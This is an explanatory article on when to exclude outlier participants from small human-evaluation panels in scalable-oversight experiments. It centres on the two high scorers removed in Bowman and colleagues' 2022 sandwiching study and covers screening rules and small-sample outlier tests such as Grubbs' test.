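# Outlier annotators in small human-evaluation panels: when to exclude them and how exclusion biases oversight experiments

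## Small panels and the study that removed its two best participants

Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems often give paid participants a task, such as answering exam questions with an AI assistant or judging which of two AI-written arguments supports the right answer, and count how often they are correct. The people whose answers or ratings an experiment uses are its panel. Panels in this field often have only three to about thirty people, and in a small panel one person can change the average substantially. If one participant in five scores 30 percentage points above the other four, the panel's average rises by six points. In a panel of thirty, the same person would raise it by one.

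An outlier is a participant whose score lies far from the rest of the panel. The cause may be expertise, luck or cheating. Researchers have to decide whether to include that person's data in the analysis, and either choice can change what the experiment appears to show. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, faced this decision twice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They hired ten people, divided them between two tasks and published results for eight, leaving out the best performer on each task.

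### Why oversight experiments use people, and so few of them

Scalable oversight research looks for ways people can reliably supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge, who knows less than either of them, picks a winner. Its success depends heavily on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow and check arguments they could never have thought of, but a biased judge may end up more firmly wrong than before. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and that only experiments could show whether people are above it. Such experiments therefore partly test the ability of the panel.

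Irving and Askell also hoped that researchers might find or train "superjudges", modeled on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals and kept their lead over years. So a participant who far outperforms the others isn't necessarily a fluke. They warned that any filter for picking good judges would need careful scrutiny because it might introduce bias. A filter that removes good participants could introduce bias too.

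On the evidence of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), a panel of language models is a poor guide to what people would do, although it would be cheaper than a human panel. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both kinds of judge on debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Models weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings, and in some settings debate lowered their accuracy.

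Human judges are slow and expensive. They need instructions and often training, and the tasks tend to be long because questions that anyone can settle at a glance are of little use for studying oversight. Selection shrinks panels further. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 650 people completed a survey that sorted them by their beliefs about COVID-19. The researchers shortlisted 158, of whom 68 went through the first phase and 51 went on to judge debates. They judged about nine debates each on average, at eleven minutes per debate. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used 21 judges picked for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges made 953 judgments on the test questions, about 45 each.

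Larger panels are possible when each person has less to do. In Carro and colleagues' study, 507 participants each judged one debate, with arguments of at most about 100 words a turn. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people through the online platform Prolific for a session with up to an hour of questions. But only five of the 39 papers on human-AI systems that *SPHERE* (2025) surveys had more than 30 participants.

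A small panel with long tasks gives the researcher detailed information about each member. A hundred answers from one person give a fair idea of how good that person is, but no idea of how many other people are equally good. To learn that, the researcher needs more people.

### What sandwiching requires

Methods for supervising systems that outperform people are hard to test before such systems exist. To get around this, Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The researcher picks a task on which an existing model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then tries to help the less capable group reach the judgments the more capable group would have made. In one of her examples, people who cannot program try to get good short functions out of a coding model. In another, people who know only one of two languages,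 and perhaps own a dictionary, try to get good translations.

Bowman and colleagues spelled out what the design demands of each party:

- **The experts** have all the knowledge and skill that the task calls for. They come in only at the end, to assess how well the non-experts did, and give no help before that.
- **The model** has most or all of what the task calls for but does not reliably apply it. When someone simply asks it for the answer, it does clearly worse than the experts.
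- **The non-experts** understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some crucial knowledge or skill. Without assistance they can neither do the task reliably nor check the model's work on it.

The non-experts represent anyone who may one day have to supervise a system that no expert can check, and the experts make it possible to check afterwards whether the non-experts succeeded. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with people without software expertise who have to guide a model in writing a product specification. It measures the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

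Most of these experiments compare two conditions. In the unassisted condition participants work without the AI system, and in the assisted condition they work with it. The difference is the uplift:

uplift = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy

Uplift is measured in percentage points, so a panel that answers 50% of questions correctly alone and 70% with the model has an uplift of 20 points. The unassisted score is both the baseline for the uplift and the evidence that the participants are non-experts. If they already know the answers, a high assisted score does not show that the model, or the method for supervising it, contributed anything. The model's score on its own also matters, because participants who merely copied its answers would match that score. Only a result above it suggests that they exercised some judgment.

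### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran their study to show that Cotra's proposal, which nobody had yet tried, was workable. They simplified it by letting participants talk with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with the answer key that came with the questions.

They hired the ten participants through Surge AI, a data-labelling startup that handled qualification, training and payment. Five people worked on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The team knew of no earlier scores by human participants on these questions, so it had no outside baseline for an ordinary person's accuracy. The other five worked on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words. Reading such a text takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes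 before the system submitted whatever answer they had chosen.

In the assisted condition, participants had a chat window beside the question, where they could talk to a 52-billion-parameter language model from 2022. Anthropic had trained it as a helpful assistant, and it is weak by present standards. For QuALITY, the interface added the text to the conversation automatically, but participants had to ask the model the questions themselves. They could also reset the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer again. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and looked these up in the text.

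Everyone in a group answered the same 200 questions, 100 with the model and 100 without it. The published averages cover the four people who remained in each group.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Four remaining participants, unassisted | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Four remaining participants, assisted | 75.4% | 76.8% |
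| Uplift | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
| Excluded participant, unassisted | 84% | 89% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model got its best result by writing out its reasoning twenty times before answering, with an automatic scorer choosing the version to use. The assisted participants beat this result by about ten points on both tasks. The paper's summary of its findings also mentions a gain of up to 36 points, which comes from pooling the four QuALITY participants in a vote weighted by their confidence. The pooled vote scored 50.0% unassisted and 86.0% assisted.

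On QuALITY, the model scored well above the unassisted participants and well below the experts, as sandwiching requires. On MMLU, the model when asked directly scored exactly the same as the four participants' unassisted average, and their pooled vote (66.0%) matched the model's best result. Even after the study excluded the strongest of the five participants, the claim that the others knew less than the model was true only by a narrow margin.

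Several features of the design affect how reliable the uplift is. The assisted condition came first, so any improvement with practice would have raised unassisted scores and made the uplift look smaller, as Bowman and colleagues point out. They do not discuss tiredness or boredom, which would have made it look larger. The two conditions also used different questions, so one batch may have been easier than the other. Because all participants in a group saw the same batch, an easy one would have raised all their scores together. This could account for a few points of the uplift, but hardly for all 18 or 28.

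The team also revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could see which ways of questioning the model worked. This departs from sandwiching, since nobody supervising a more capable system would have an answer key to learn from. The effect on scores seems to have been slight. Between the first and second halves of the assisted condition, two of the four remaining MMLU participants and three of the four on QuALITY improved, and the average gain was 0.7%.

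Participants also had no direct incentive to be accurate. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour for active work, whether or not their answers were right. But the researchers wrote in the instructions that they wanted to know whether participants could get 80 or 90% of the questions right with the assistant's help. In their experience, everyone made a serious effort, and each participant sent in several pages of questions and comments.

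The cost of wages did not rule out a panel of more than five people. Two hundred QuALITY questions at five minutes each take less than seventeen hours, so at the minimum rate, paying all five people for their answering time would have cost no more than about $1,700. The greater burden was probably the researchers' own time, because they talked at length with the participants and studied their transcripts and notes. They wrote that they had put the quality of the work before its quantity.

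### The two exclusions

In each group, one participant scored far above the rest in the unassisted condition. On MMLU, this participant scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the other four. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both also beat the model's best result, by 18 and 22 points respectively.

Bowman and colleagues dropped both participants from the results, arguing that keeping them would probably have violated a key assumption of sandwiching, that participants lack some knowledge or skill the model can supply. The two participants' scores largely support this argument. The MMLU participant came within six points of the estimate for experts. The QuALITY participant, with five minutes per text, came within five points of what careful readers achieve with no time limit.

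The researchers thought the two participants did so well because they were "unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading respectively". They based this on other dealings with the participants, which they do not describe further. They also admitted that they could not fully rule out some form of cheating. The unassisted condition allowed no outside resources, including web search, and the researchers mention no check that would have caught someone using them.

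The paper lists this exclusion among its limitations, calling it "a real but unavoidable selection effect". The researchers wrote that removing such participants makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's assistance fails to help at all, and a person who already knows most of the answers could easily be such a case. The exclusion also lowered the unassisted average, which is the baseline for the uplift, because the researchers removed one person from each group for scoring too high without assistance. With the two put back, the baselines rise to about 63% and 57%. The effect on the uplift is harder to establish because the paper gives no assisted score for either participant. Their assisted answers must have existed when the researchers made the decision, since the assisted condition came first.

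None of this shows that the exclusions were wrong. The researchers openly reported the two scores, their reason for removing the participants, and the doubt about cheating. The experiment has since become a standard reference for work on sandwiching. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they were concerned instead that the remaining participants may have succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not.

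Bowman and colleagues give no cutoff score for excluding a participant and no exclusion rule fixed before the answers came in. It is unclear whether they could have written such a rule, or whether a test before the experiment would have made the selection effect avoidable. Four people are a weak basis for calling a fifth abnormal, and the case doesn't establish how far away a score must lie before chance stops being a reasonable explanation. A participant could score 84% by being good at trivia or by looking up answers in a second browser window, and it is not obvious what evidence would distinguish the two. If the population the researchers want to draw conclusions about includes a few people like the two who were dropped, it is also uncertain whom an uplift of 18 or 28 points describes. Finally, both exclusions relied on an answer key, which nobody has in the situations scalable oversight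 is meant for. We don't know whether anyone in those situations would have noticed these two participants, or whether they would have looked like the best members of the panel or the worst.

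## Deciding in advance who belongs in the panel

Whether an honest high scorer belongs in a panel depends on the target population, the people the researchers want to draw a conclusion about. Someone who answers 84% of exam questions correctly without help does not represent people who lack the knowledge well. The same person is an unusual but real member of a data-labelling company's workforce, and an ideal recruit for a study of how good human oversight can get.

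### Three research questions and nine verdicts

Sandwiching experiments test whether people can supervise a model on tasks they lack the knowledge to do alone. The non-experts represent anyone who knows less than the system they supervise, which may one day include the best experts. Studying non-experts is therefore useful even though the supervisors of very capable future systems will presumably be the best people available. A participant who can already do the task alone is unsuitable for the panel, even if they take part honestly, because they don't represent a supervisor who knows less than the system.

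A company that buys ratings from a labelling firm wants to know how well a typical hired worker does. It gets whomever the firm sends, so if one worker in five is brilliant, the average should reflect that. Other researchers want to know what the best available human oversight can achieve. The superjudges Irving and Askell hope for are relevant to this second question, and the top scorer's result may be the study's most important finding.

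A high score may come from expertise (here, any honest knowledge or talent), from rule-breaking, such as searching the web when the instructions forbid it, or from luck. Researchers often cannot tell which.

| Research question | Expertise | Rule-breaking | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people who lack the knowledge supervise the model? | Exclude. This person has the knowledge. | Exclude. The score does not show what the person knows. | Exclude if luck is implausible, since both other causes disqualify. Otherwise keep. |
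| How does a typical hired worker do? | Keep. Some hired workers are this good. | Exclude from the accuracy figures, but report how often it happened, because workers may do the same on the job. | Keep, and also give the result without this person. |
| What is the best human oversight available? | Keep, and look for more people like this. | Exclude. The outside source deserves the credit. | Retest before deciding, because the conclusion may rest on this one person. |

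If a study is about people who lack the relevant knowledge, researchers don't need to find out whether a high scorer was an expert or a cheat. Bowman and colleagues admitted some doubt about cheating, but it does little harm to their decision for this reason. It would have mattered a great deal if they had been studying typical workers.

They were also making a claim about typical workers, because their experiment was meant to show that "typical careful human participants perform poorly on their own" and that the same participants improve with the model's help. The exclusions suit the claim about improvement but not the one about typical participants, since one in five of the people hired for each task performed very well alone. With the excluded participant back in, the MMLU group's unassisted average is about 63%, which is higher than the model's score when asked directly (57.2%) and three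 points below the model's best result. On QuALITY, the average of about 57% is still below both of the model's results but is within about three points of the lower one.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by describing the target population in a sentence before they hire anyone, for example "adults fluent in English who would get fewer than 70% of these questions right without help". They can then use that description as most of their exclusion rule.

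### Setting eligibility without using the outcome

The researchers then need a way to identify who fits the description. The 2022 experiment used the unassisted score, which was also the baseline for the uplift. Information that plays no part in the results, such as credentials or a separate test, is safer.

The easiest way to choose panel members in advance is by their credentials. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For their first study, they preregistered a plan to recruit people who had no professional experience in medicine or law, had no experience with Lojban, and had taken a test of logical reasoning. They lifted the restriction after a pilot with 20 such people because too many candidates dropped out after the initial test. As the preregistration allowed, they then opened the study to any British user of Prolific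 with a good approval record and a suitable computer. In their second study, they asked 116 participants about their backgrounds, and 16 reported professional experience in medicine and ten in law, counting students of those subjects. Without a restriction, about one participant in seven had some training in medicine, and a quarter of the questions were about surgery.

Credentials also miss talents such as trivia and speed-reading, which Bowman and colleagues suspected in their two outliers. A short screening test would probably have identified both people. For MMLU, the researchers could have given each candidate 30 extra questions and turned away anyone who got more than 21 right. By the binomial distribution, a person whose true accuracy is 84% would exceed that limit about 96% of the time, and a person whose true accuracy is 57% would exceed it about 5% of the time. The QuALITY outlier's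 accuracy was further from the rest of the panel's, so a test of ten questions with a limit of seven correct answers would have turned away 91% of people as good as the outlier and 5% of people like the other four. The QuALITY test would have taken each candidate 50 minutes.

A screening test could have avoided part of the selection effect that Bowman and colleagues called unavoidable. The test would still have kept strong candidates out, but the unassisted score would then have been a new measurement of people already admitted, and no one would have left the panel for scoring high on it. Candidates who learn that a high score disqualifies them can fail on purpose, so researchers should pay everyone who takes the test, whatever their score, and keep the cutoff secret until recruitment is over.

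Screening can also favour strong participants. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 judges first took part in consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, using "performance metrics" that favoured thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy, but this compares a selected group with the larger pool it came from. The selection hardly changed what the judges knew at the start, since before any AI involvement they were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions. It may well have changed how skilfully they weighed arguments, which is what the experiment was about. The debate judges had also already practised in the consultancy sessions.

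A third method is to set score limits on a pre-test that everyone takes as part of the experiment. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study whether AI tutors prepare students for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, as well as human tutors do. Students took a 27-question pre-test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions. To be eligible, they needed 5 to 24 correct answers on the mathematical pre-test or 4 to 24 on the verbal one. Lower scores were no better than guessing, and higher scores left too little room for improvement. The researchers discarded 304 records for high scores and 308 for low ones. They did not filter by second-test scores or by how much a student had learned, though they did drop students who left either test unfinished or rushed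 through it.

Students took the pre-test before their hour of tutoring or videos, so the limits could not favour one kind of tutor. An oversight experiment could use the same method but would need different limits, because 24 out of 27 is 89%, and the MMLU participant whom Bowman and colleagues removed would have passed.

Using the same pre-test both to select people and to measure their starting point can also distort the results. Some students score just over the upper limit through luck and have to leave, while equally able students stay in because they had a bad day. The remaining average is then slightly too low, so any later gain looks slightly too large. The lower limit has the opposite effect. Northcutt and colleagues use the pre-test as their baseline, but their comparison group without tutoring faced the same limits, so the distortion should largely cancel out between groups. It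 would not cancel out in an experiment like the 2022 one, where researchers compare participants only with themselves, so they would need new questions for the baseline.

An exclusion rule can bias a comparison even if it ignores the outcome. Northcutt and colleagues also dropped 186 students who took too little part in the AI tutoring. Students in the AI group needed at least three messages and five attempts at practice questions, while those in the comparison group only had to spend five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The stricter rule probably removed unmotivated students from the AI group and left similar students in the comparison group, which would make the AI tutors look more effective than they were.

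### Why "scored above the model" is an unstable criterion

Bowman and colleagues gave a second reason for excluding the two participants, that both had beaten the model's best result. This fits the sandwiching design, but whether a person is excluded under such a rule can depend on how the researchers prompt the model. On MMLU, their model scored 57.2% when asked directly, 61.9% when first shown five questions with answers, and 65.6% when it also reasoned at length. A participant who scored 63% unassisted would have beaten the first two scores but not the third.

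Replacing the model has the same effect. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had medical students discuss exam questions with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 26 of 30 pairs, the model initially did better than the student on the questions they discussed. A rule excluding people who outscore the model would have removed the other four students. With a stronger model, it might have removed none, even though the students' medical knowledge would have been the same.

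Models now improve fast enough for this to matter within a single project. Northcutt and colleagues note that Google's Gemini Flash went from 76% to 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, between May and September 2026. A person able to complete 80% of those tasks would have been excluded in May for outscoring the model but accepted in September. Once a model outscores everyone, the rule excludes nobody, including real experts. A fixed score limit on a screening test doesn't change as models improve, and researchers can check separately whether the model is still far enough ahead of the panel.

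### What recent studies exclude

Most exclusion rules in recent studies target careless or weak participants. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to read an AI debate about a detective story and decide which side accused the real culprit, to test whether rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon would sway them. The researchers removed 31 of the 400 people who finished, two for failing a simple question about the story and 29 for reading faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistration mentioned comprehension and attention checks without defining them, and it set no limit on reading speed.

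The limit was also stricter than the interface, which let participants move on at a pace of 600 words a minute, so people could follow every instruction and still be excluded from the analysis. A rule meant to exclude careless readers can also exclude skilled ones. The excluded speed-reader, for example, may have read 1,000 words a minute, the pace needed to finish a 5,000-word QuALITY text in five minutes.

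Sheffer and colleagues removed students whose accuracy was not significantly better than chance, to guard against random guessing. This affected seven of 60 students in an experiment with two-option questions and none of 32 in one with four options. The rule can also remove students who weren't guessing. On 42 two-option questions, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires 27 correct answers, or 64%, so a student who tries to answer correctly and gets 60% right is removed. The researchers limited the rule's effect by dropping these students only from analyses of individuals. They kept everyone in analyses of whole discussion groups, since the low-scoring students had talked with the other members.

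| Study | Panel | Rule | Removed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10, in two groups of five | Unassisted score far above the others' and above the model's best | 2 | High scorers |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 after exclusions | Pre-test score above 24, or below 5 (mathematical) or 4 (verbal), out of 27 | 304 records above, 308 below | High and low scorers |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | No professional experience in medicine or law, none with Lojban | Rule dropped after the pilot | Likely high scorers |
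| Liu and colleagues | 400 | Failed story question, or read over 400 words a minute | 2 and 29 | Careless participants |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 | Weaker engagement and reasoning in the first phase | 17 not chosen for the debates | Low performers |
| Sheffer and colleagues | 60 and 32 | Accuracy not significantly above chance | 7 and 0 | Low scorers |

Rules that exclude high scorers seem to be uncommon, though six studies are too few to say how uncommon. Two of the six applied such a rule, and a third planned something similar. Only Bowman and colleagues removed people for doing well in the experiment itself. Researchers more often seek out good participants, as Khan and colleagues did when they chose their judges.

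Rules that exclude low scorers also bias results, because they raise the panel's accuracy. That is acceptable in a study of the best available oversight but misleading in a study of typical workers. Sandwiching experiments need participants who try hard but know little, and a rule that requires an above-chance score without assistance would remove some of them.

### Removing answers instead of people

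Excluding a whole person can discard usable answers, because sandwiching only requires that participants lack the knowledge for the questions they answer. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, a medical student could not stand in for a non-expert on the 12 surgery questions but may be able to on the other 36. Researchers can instead remove person-question pairs, excluding a participant's response only when they already knew the answer.

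A rough calculation for the 2022 study shows how much difference this could make. Assume that participants either know the answer to a four-option question or guess at random. If they know a share k of the answers, their accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/4, so

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The excluded MMLU participant, who scored 84%, would have known about 79 answers in 100. The other four averaged 57.2% and would have known about 43 each, or 172 in total. Excluding the outlier therefore removed less than a third of the answers that panel members already knew.

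To remove pairs, researchers have to ask for an answer and a confidence rating before the participant gets any help. Recchia and colleagues did this in both of their studies. Bowman and colleagues used different questions in the two conditions, so nobody knows which of the assisted questions their participants could have answered alone. Asking first takes time, and it might also improve performance. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the question.

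If researchers also remove pairs, but only those with confident and right answers, they lower unassisted accuracy on the rest, and the uplift will look too large. It is fairer to compare the assisted answers with the model's own accuracy on the same pairs, or to compare two methods of oversight after applying the same rule to both.

### Did the remaining participants already know the answers?

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of existing knowledge in the transcripts of the 2022 study. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. In Bowman and colleagues' replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. Accuracy in the original study was highest when participants sent no messages. On QuALITY there was no such pattern. The averages for right and wrong answers were 4.53 and 4.54 in the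 original study, and 4.35 and 4.59 in the replication.

Recchia and colleagues infer that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model, and that this may explain part of the gain. They argue that this strategy would have been of little use on QuALITY, because nobody had time to read the whole text. If they are right about MMLU, the result is less encouraging than it looked, because a person and a model can outperform either one alone this way without the person catching any of the model's errors. The advantage also disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

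But a simpler explanation is that hard questions may lead people both to send more messages and to give more wrong answers, whatever they happen to know. Recchia and colleagues report tests that compare all right answers with all wrong ones, without holding the question constant. The data would allow a better test, since the same four people answered every question. If personal knowledge explains the pattern, the people who sent few messages on any given question should have done better than those who sent many.

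Sheffer and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect evidence. Students first answered 50 questions on children's medicine on their own, then chose which ones to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo. They had been right 53.7% of the time on the questions they discussed, while the average for all students on those questions was 64.9%. On questions for which a student received no response from the model, the figures were 89.7% and 78.0%. The discussed questions were therefore 13 points harder for students overall, but the students' own accuracy differed by 36 points, which suggests that most of the difference came from what each student knew. Starting a discussion differs from sending more messages, and these were medical students using a different model, but the result makes it likely that both explanations are partly right.

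A simple calculation also supports Recchia and colleagues' reading of MMLU. If participants knew 43% of the answers and accepted the model's answer on the rest, and if the model was right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they would have scored about 76%. They scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below their actual score of 76.8%, so participants may have contributed something more on that task, perhaps by checking the model's quotations against the text.

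This shows only that the strategy could have produced the whole MMLU result, and the assumption about the model is generous. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 75.3% of the questions that Sheffer and colleagues' students discussed, compared with 90.1% of those where they saw its answer without discussing it. If Anthropic's model was also weaker where people needed help, the MMLU participants must have corrected some of its mistakes. Either way, the participants left after the best one was removed lacked the relevant knowledge on somewhat more than half of the questions, not all of them.

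### Checking the gap for the panel as a whole

Even a carefully chosen panel of non-experts is useful only if the model has a real advantage over them. A research group at New York University built a test for this into two pilots with five people who could not program. The participants saw a short piece of code and an input, and chose which of two outputs the code would produce. Either two models debated the question, or a single model argued for one output, which was the wrong one half the time.

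The researchers expected that, with a large enough gap in ability, a model arguing for the wrong output would often fool people who don't understand code. But accuracy with a single adviser was so high that they concluded the setting was not a valid test of debate. The models, GPT-4 Turbo in one pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the other, could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, and on harder questions they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued.

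Each pilot included only ten sessions with a single adviser, two per person, so this check could reveal only a gross failure. It could not have shown whether any one of the five people didn't belong in the panel. But excluding anyone would not have helped, because the weakness was in the models. The group abandoned the project in that form before paying for a full experiment.

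## Judging whether one score is out of line in a panel of five

A participant who far outscores the rest of the panel may have been lucky with the questions, or may be much better than most of the people the researchers could have hired. With 100 questions and five participants, as in the 2022 experiment, researchers can rule out luck almost completely but learn very little about how rare such a strong participant is.

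### Luck on the questions

Every test score depends partly on chance, because a different set of equally hard questions might have suited the participant better or worse. The standard error is the typical size of this effect, and for a person with accuracy p on m questions it is √(p(1 − p)/m). To get the standard error of the gap between two independent scores, researchers square both standard errors, add them and take the square root.

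Bowman and colleagues reported that the excluded MMLU participant got 84 of 100 questions right without help, while the other four averaged 57.2% over 400 answers. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.84 × 0.16/100 + 0.572 × 0.428/400) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. The gap itself is 26.8 points, six times as large. On QuALITY, the gap is about 40 points and the standard error 4.0.

This calculation assumes that answers are independent and that each person has the same chance of being right on every question. Some questions are harder than others, but all five people answered the same ones, so the real standard error of the gap is probably a little smaller than 4.4 points. The calculation also doesn't account for the researchers picking out the best of five people after seeing the scores, which makes a large gap more likely, but the correction for this is far too small to matter. By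 the binomial distribution, a person whose true accuracy is 57.2% would get 84 or more right about once in 100 million tests, and at least one of five such people would do so about once in 20 million. Someone who knew 43 of the answers and guessed the other 57 would need 41 lucky guesses to reach 84, when about 14 would be expected.

Luck could plausibly explain a high score on a shorter test. If five people with a true accuracy of 57.2% each answered only 20 questions, at least one of them would get 17 or more right in about 4% of panels.

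### How rare such a person is

After 100 questions, the MMLU participant's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%, which is precise enough to show that this person was much better than the other four. It is much harder to estimate what share of the labelling company's workforce performs this well. One strong performer among five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a share anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

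Statistical rules for outliers try to get around the problem by comparing a person's distance from the rest of the panel with the spread of the panel's scores. The most familiar measure is the z-score:

z = (score − mean)/s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, researchers add up the squared distances from the mean, divide by n − 1, where n is the number of people, and take the square root. Many then flag anyone whose z-score is above 2 or 3. Leys, Ley and Klein argued against flagging at three standard deviations in *Detecting outliers* (2013), when it was still common.

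In a panel of five, neither rule can ever flag anyone. Suppose that n − 1 participants all score x and the last one scores x + d. The mean is x + d/n, so the top scorer is (n − 1)d/n above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to (n − 1)d²/n, which makes the standard deviation d/√n. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

largest possible z = (n − 1)/√n

If the other participants differ from one another, the standard deviation grows while the top scorer's distance from the mean stays the same, so no panel can exceed this limit. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give the limit as 1.79 for five people, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven. For six people it is 2.04. A rule of two standard deviations can therefore flag someone only in a panel of at least six, and a rule of three only in a panel of at least eleven.

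The gap d has dropped out of the formula, so four scores of 57% and one of 58% give the same z-score, 1.79, as four scores of 57% and one of 100%. This limit can be mistaken for a property of the data. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found that z-scores stopped at 3.474 in records of more than 45,000 groups of 14 disk drives. The team that had supplied the records attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14.

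### Grubbs' test

Grubbs' test uses the same z-score for the most extreme person but takes the limit into account by lowering the cut-off in small samples. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives the cut-off as

((n − 1)/√n) × √(t²/(n − 2 + t²))

where t comes from the t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails that allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from few people. It has n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a test at the 5% level, t is the value that chance exceeds with probability 0.05/n if only high outliers are of interest (a one-sided test), or 0.05/2n if low ones are too (a two-sided test). If all the scores come from one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the test will flag somebody in 5% of panels.

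*Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) lists a one-sided cut-off of 1.672 and a two-sided cut-off of 1.715 for a panel of five. Both are close to the maximum possible value of 1.79, so the test has little room to distinguish an outlier from an ordinary highest score.

An invented panel has scores of 52, 55, 58, 64 and 84%. The mean is 62.6 and the standard deviation is 12.8, so the top scorer has a z-score of 1.677. The one-sided test flags this person by a margin of 0.005, but the two-sided test does not. With one fewer correct answer, neither test would have flagged them. The two-sided test would have flagged them only if they had scored at least 91%.

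A plan to use "Grubbs' test at the 5% level" would not settle whether this score is an outlier, because the cut-off depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Grubbs' own table gives a one-sided cut-off of 1.672, while *Detecting outliers with Grubbs' test*, a help page for GraphPad's statistics software, gives only the two-sided cut-off of 1.71. The one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers decided beforehand to exclude only high scorers. If they would also have excluded someone who scored 20%, they need the two-sided test. Grubbs noted a general recommendation to use a low level such as 1%, for which the one-sided cut-off is 1.749. At that level, even a perfect score in this panel would not count as an outlier, because its z-score would be 1.743.

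Leaving the suspected outlier out of the mean and standard deviation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The other four members of the invented panel average 57.25% with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the top scorer is more than five standard deviations above their mean. But a standard deviation estimated from four people is very uncertain. After using the t distribution to account for this uncertainty, and correcting for having picked the most extreme of five people, the probability of such a result by chance is 4.6%, the same as in the one-sided Grubbs' test.

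The published 2022 averages imply that Grubbs' test would have flagged the MMLU participant only if the standard deviation of the other four scores was below 5.3 points (one-sided) or 4.1 points (two-sided). On 100 questions, chance alone can give the scores of equally able people a standard deviation of up to about five points. The test might well have missed a person whose lead over the others was six times its standard error, because it only compares people's scores with one another and doesn't account for each person having answered 100 questions.

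### Rules based on the median

One high score pulls up both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the high score look less extreme. Leys and colleagues therefore recommended the median absolute deviation. Researchers find the median score, calculate everyone's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. In the invented panel, the median score is 58, the distances are 6, 3, 0, 6 and 26, and their median is 6. Iglewicz and Hoaglin turn this into a modified z-score:

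0.6745 × (score − median)/median absolute deviation

The factor 0.6745 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score in large normal samples. The top scorer gets 0.6745 × 26/6, or 2.92.

There is no agreed cut-off. The GitHub script *Outlier removal in R with MAD criterion*, which smithdanielle based on the article by Leys and colleagues, uses 2.5. Other researchers use 3, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest 3.5. They also describe the boxplot rule, which flags any score more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. The quartiles here are 55 and 64, so the limit is 64 + 1.5 × 9, or 77.5.

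| Rule | Top scorer's value | Cut-off | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.68 | 2 | No, and impossible with five people |
| Grubbs, one-sided, 5% | 1.677 | 1.672 | Yes |
| Grubbs, two-sided, 5% | 1.677 | 1.715 | No |
| Grubbs, one-sided, 1% | 1.677 | 1.749 | No |
| Median absolute deviation, lenient | 2.92 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Median absolute deviation, middle | 2.92 | 3 | No |
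| Median absolute deviation, strict | 2.92 | 3.5 | No |
| Boxplot | 84% | 77.5% | Yes |

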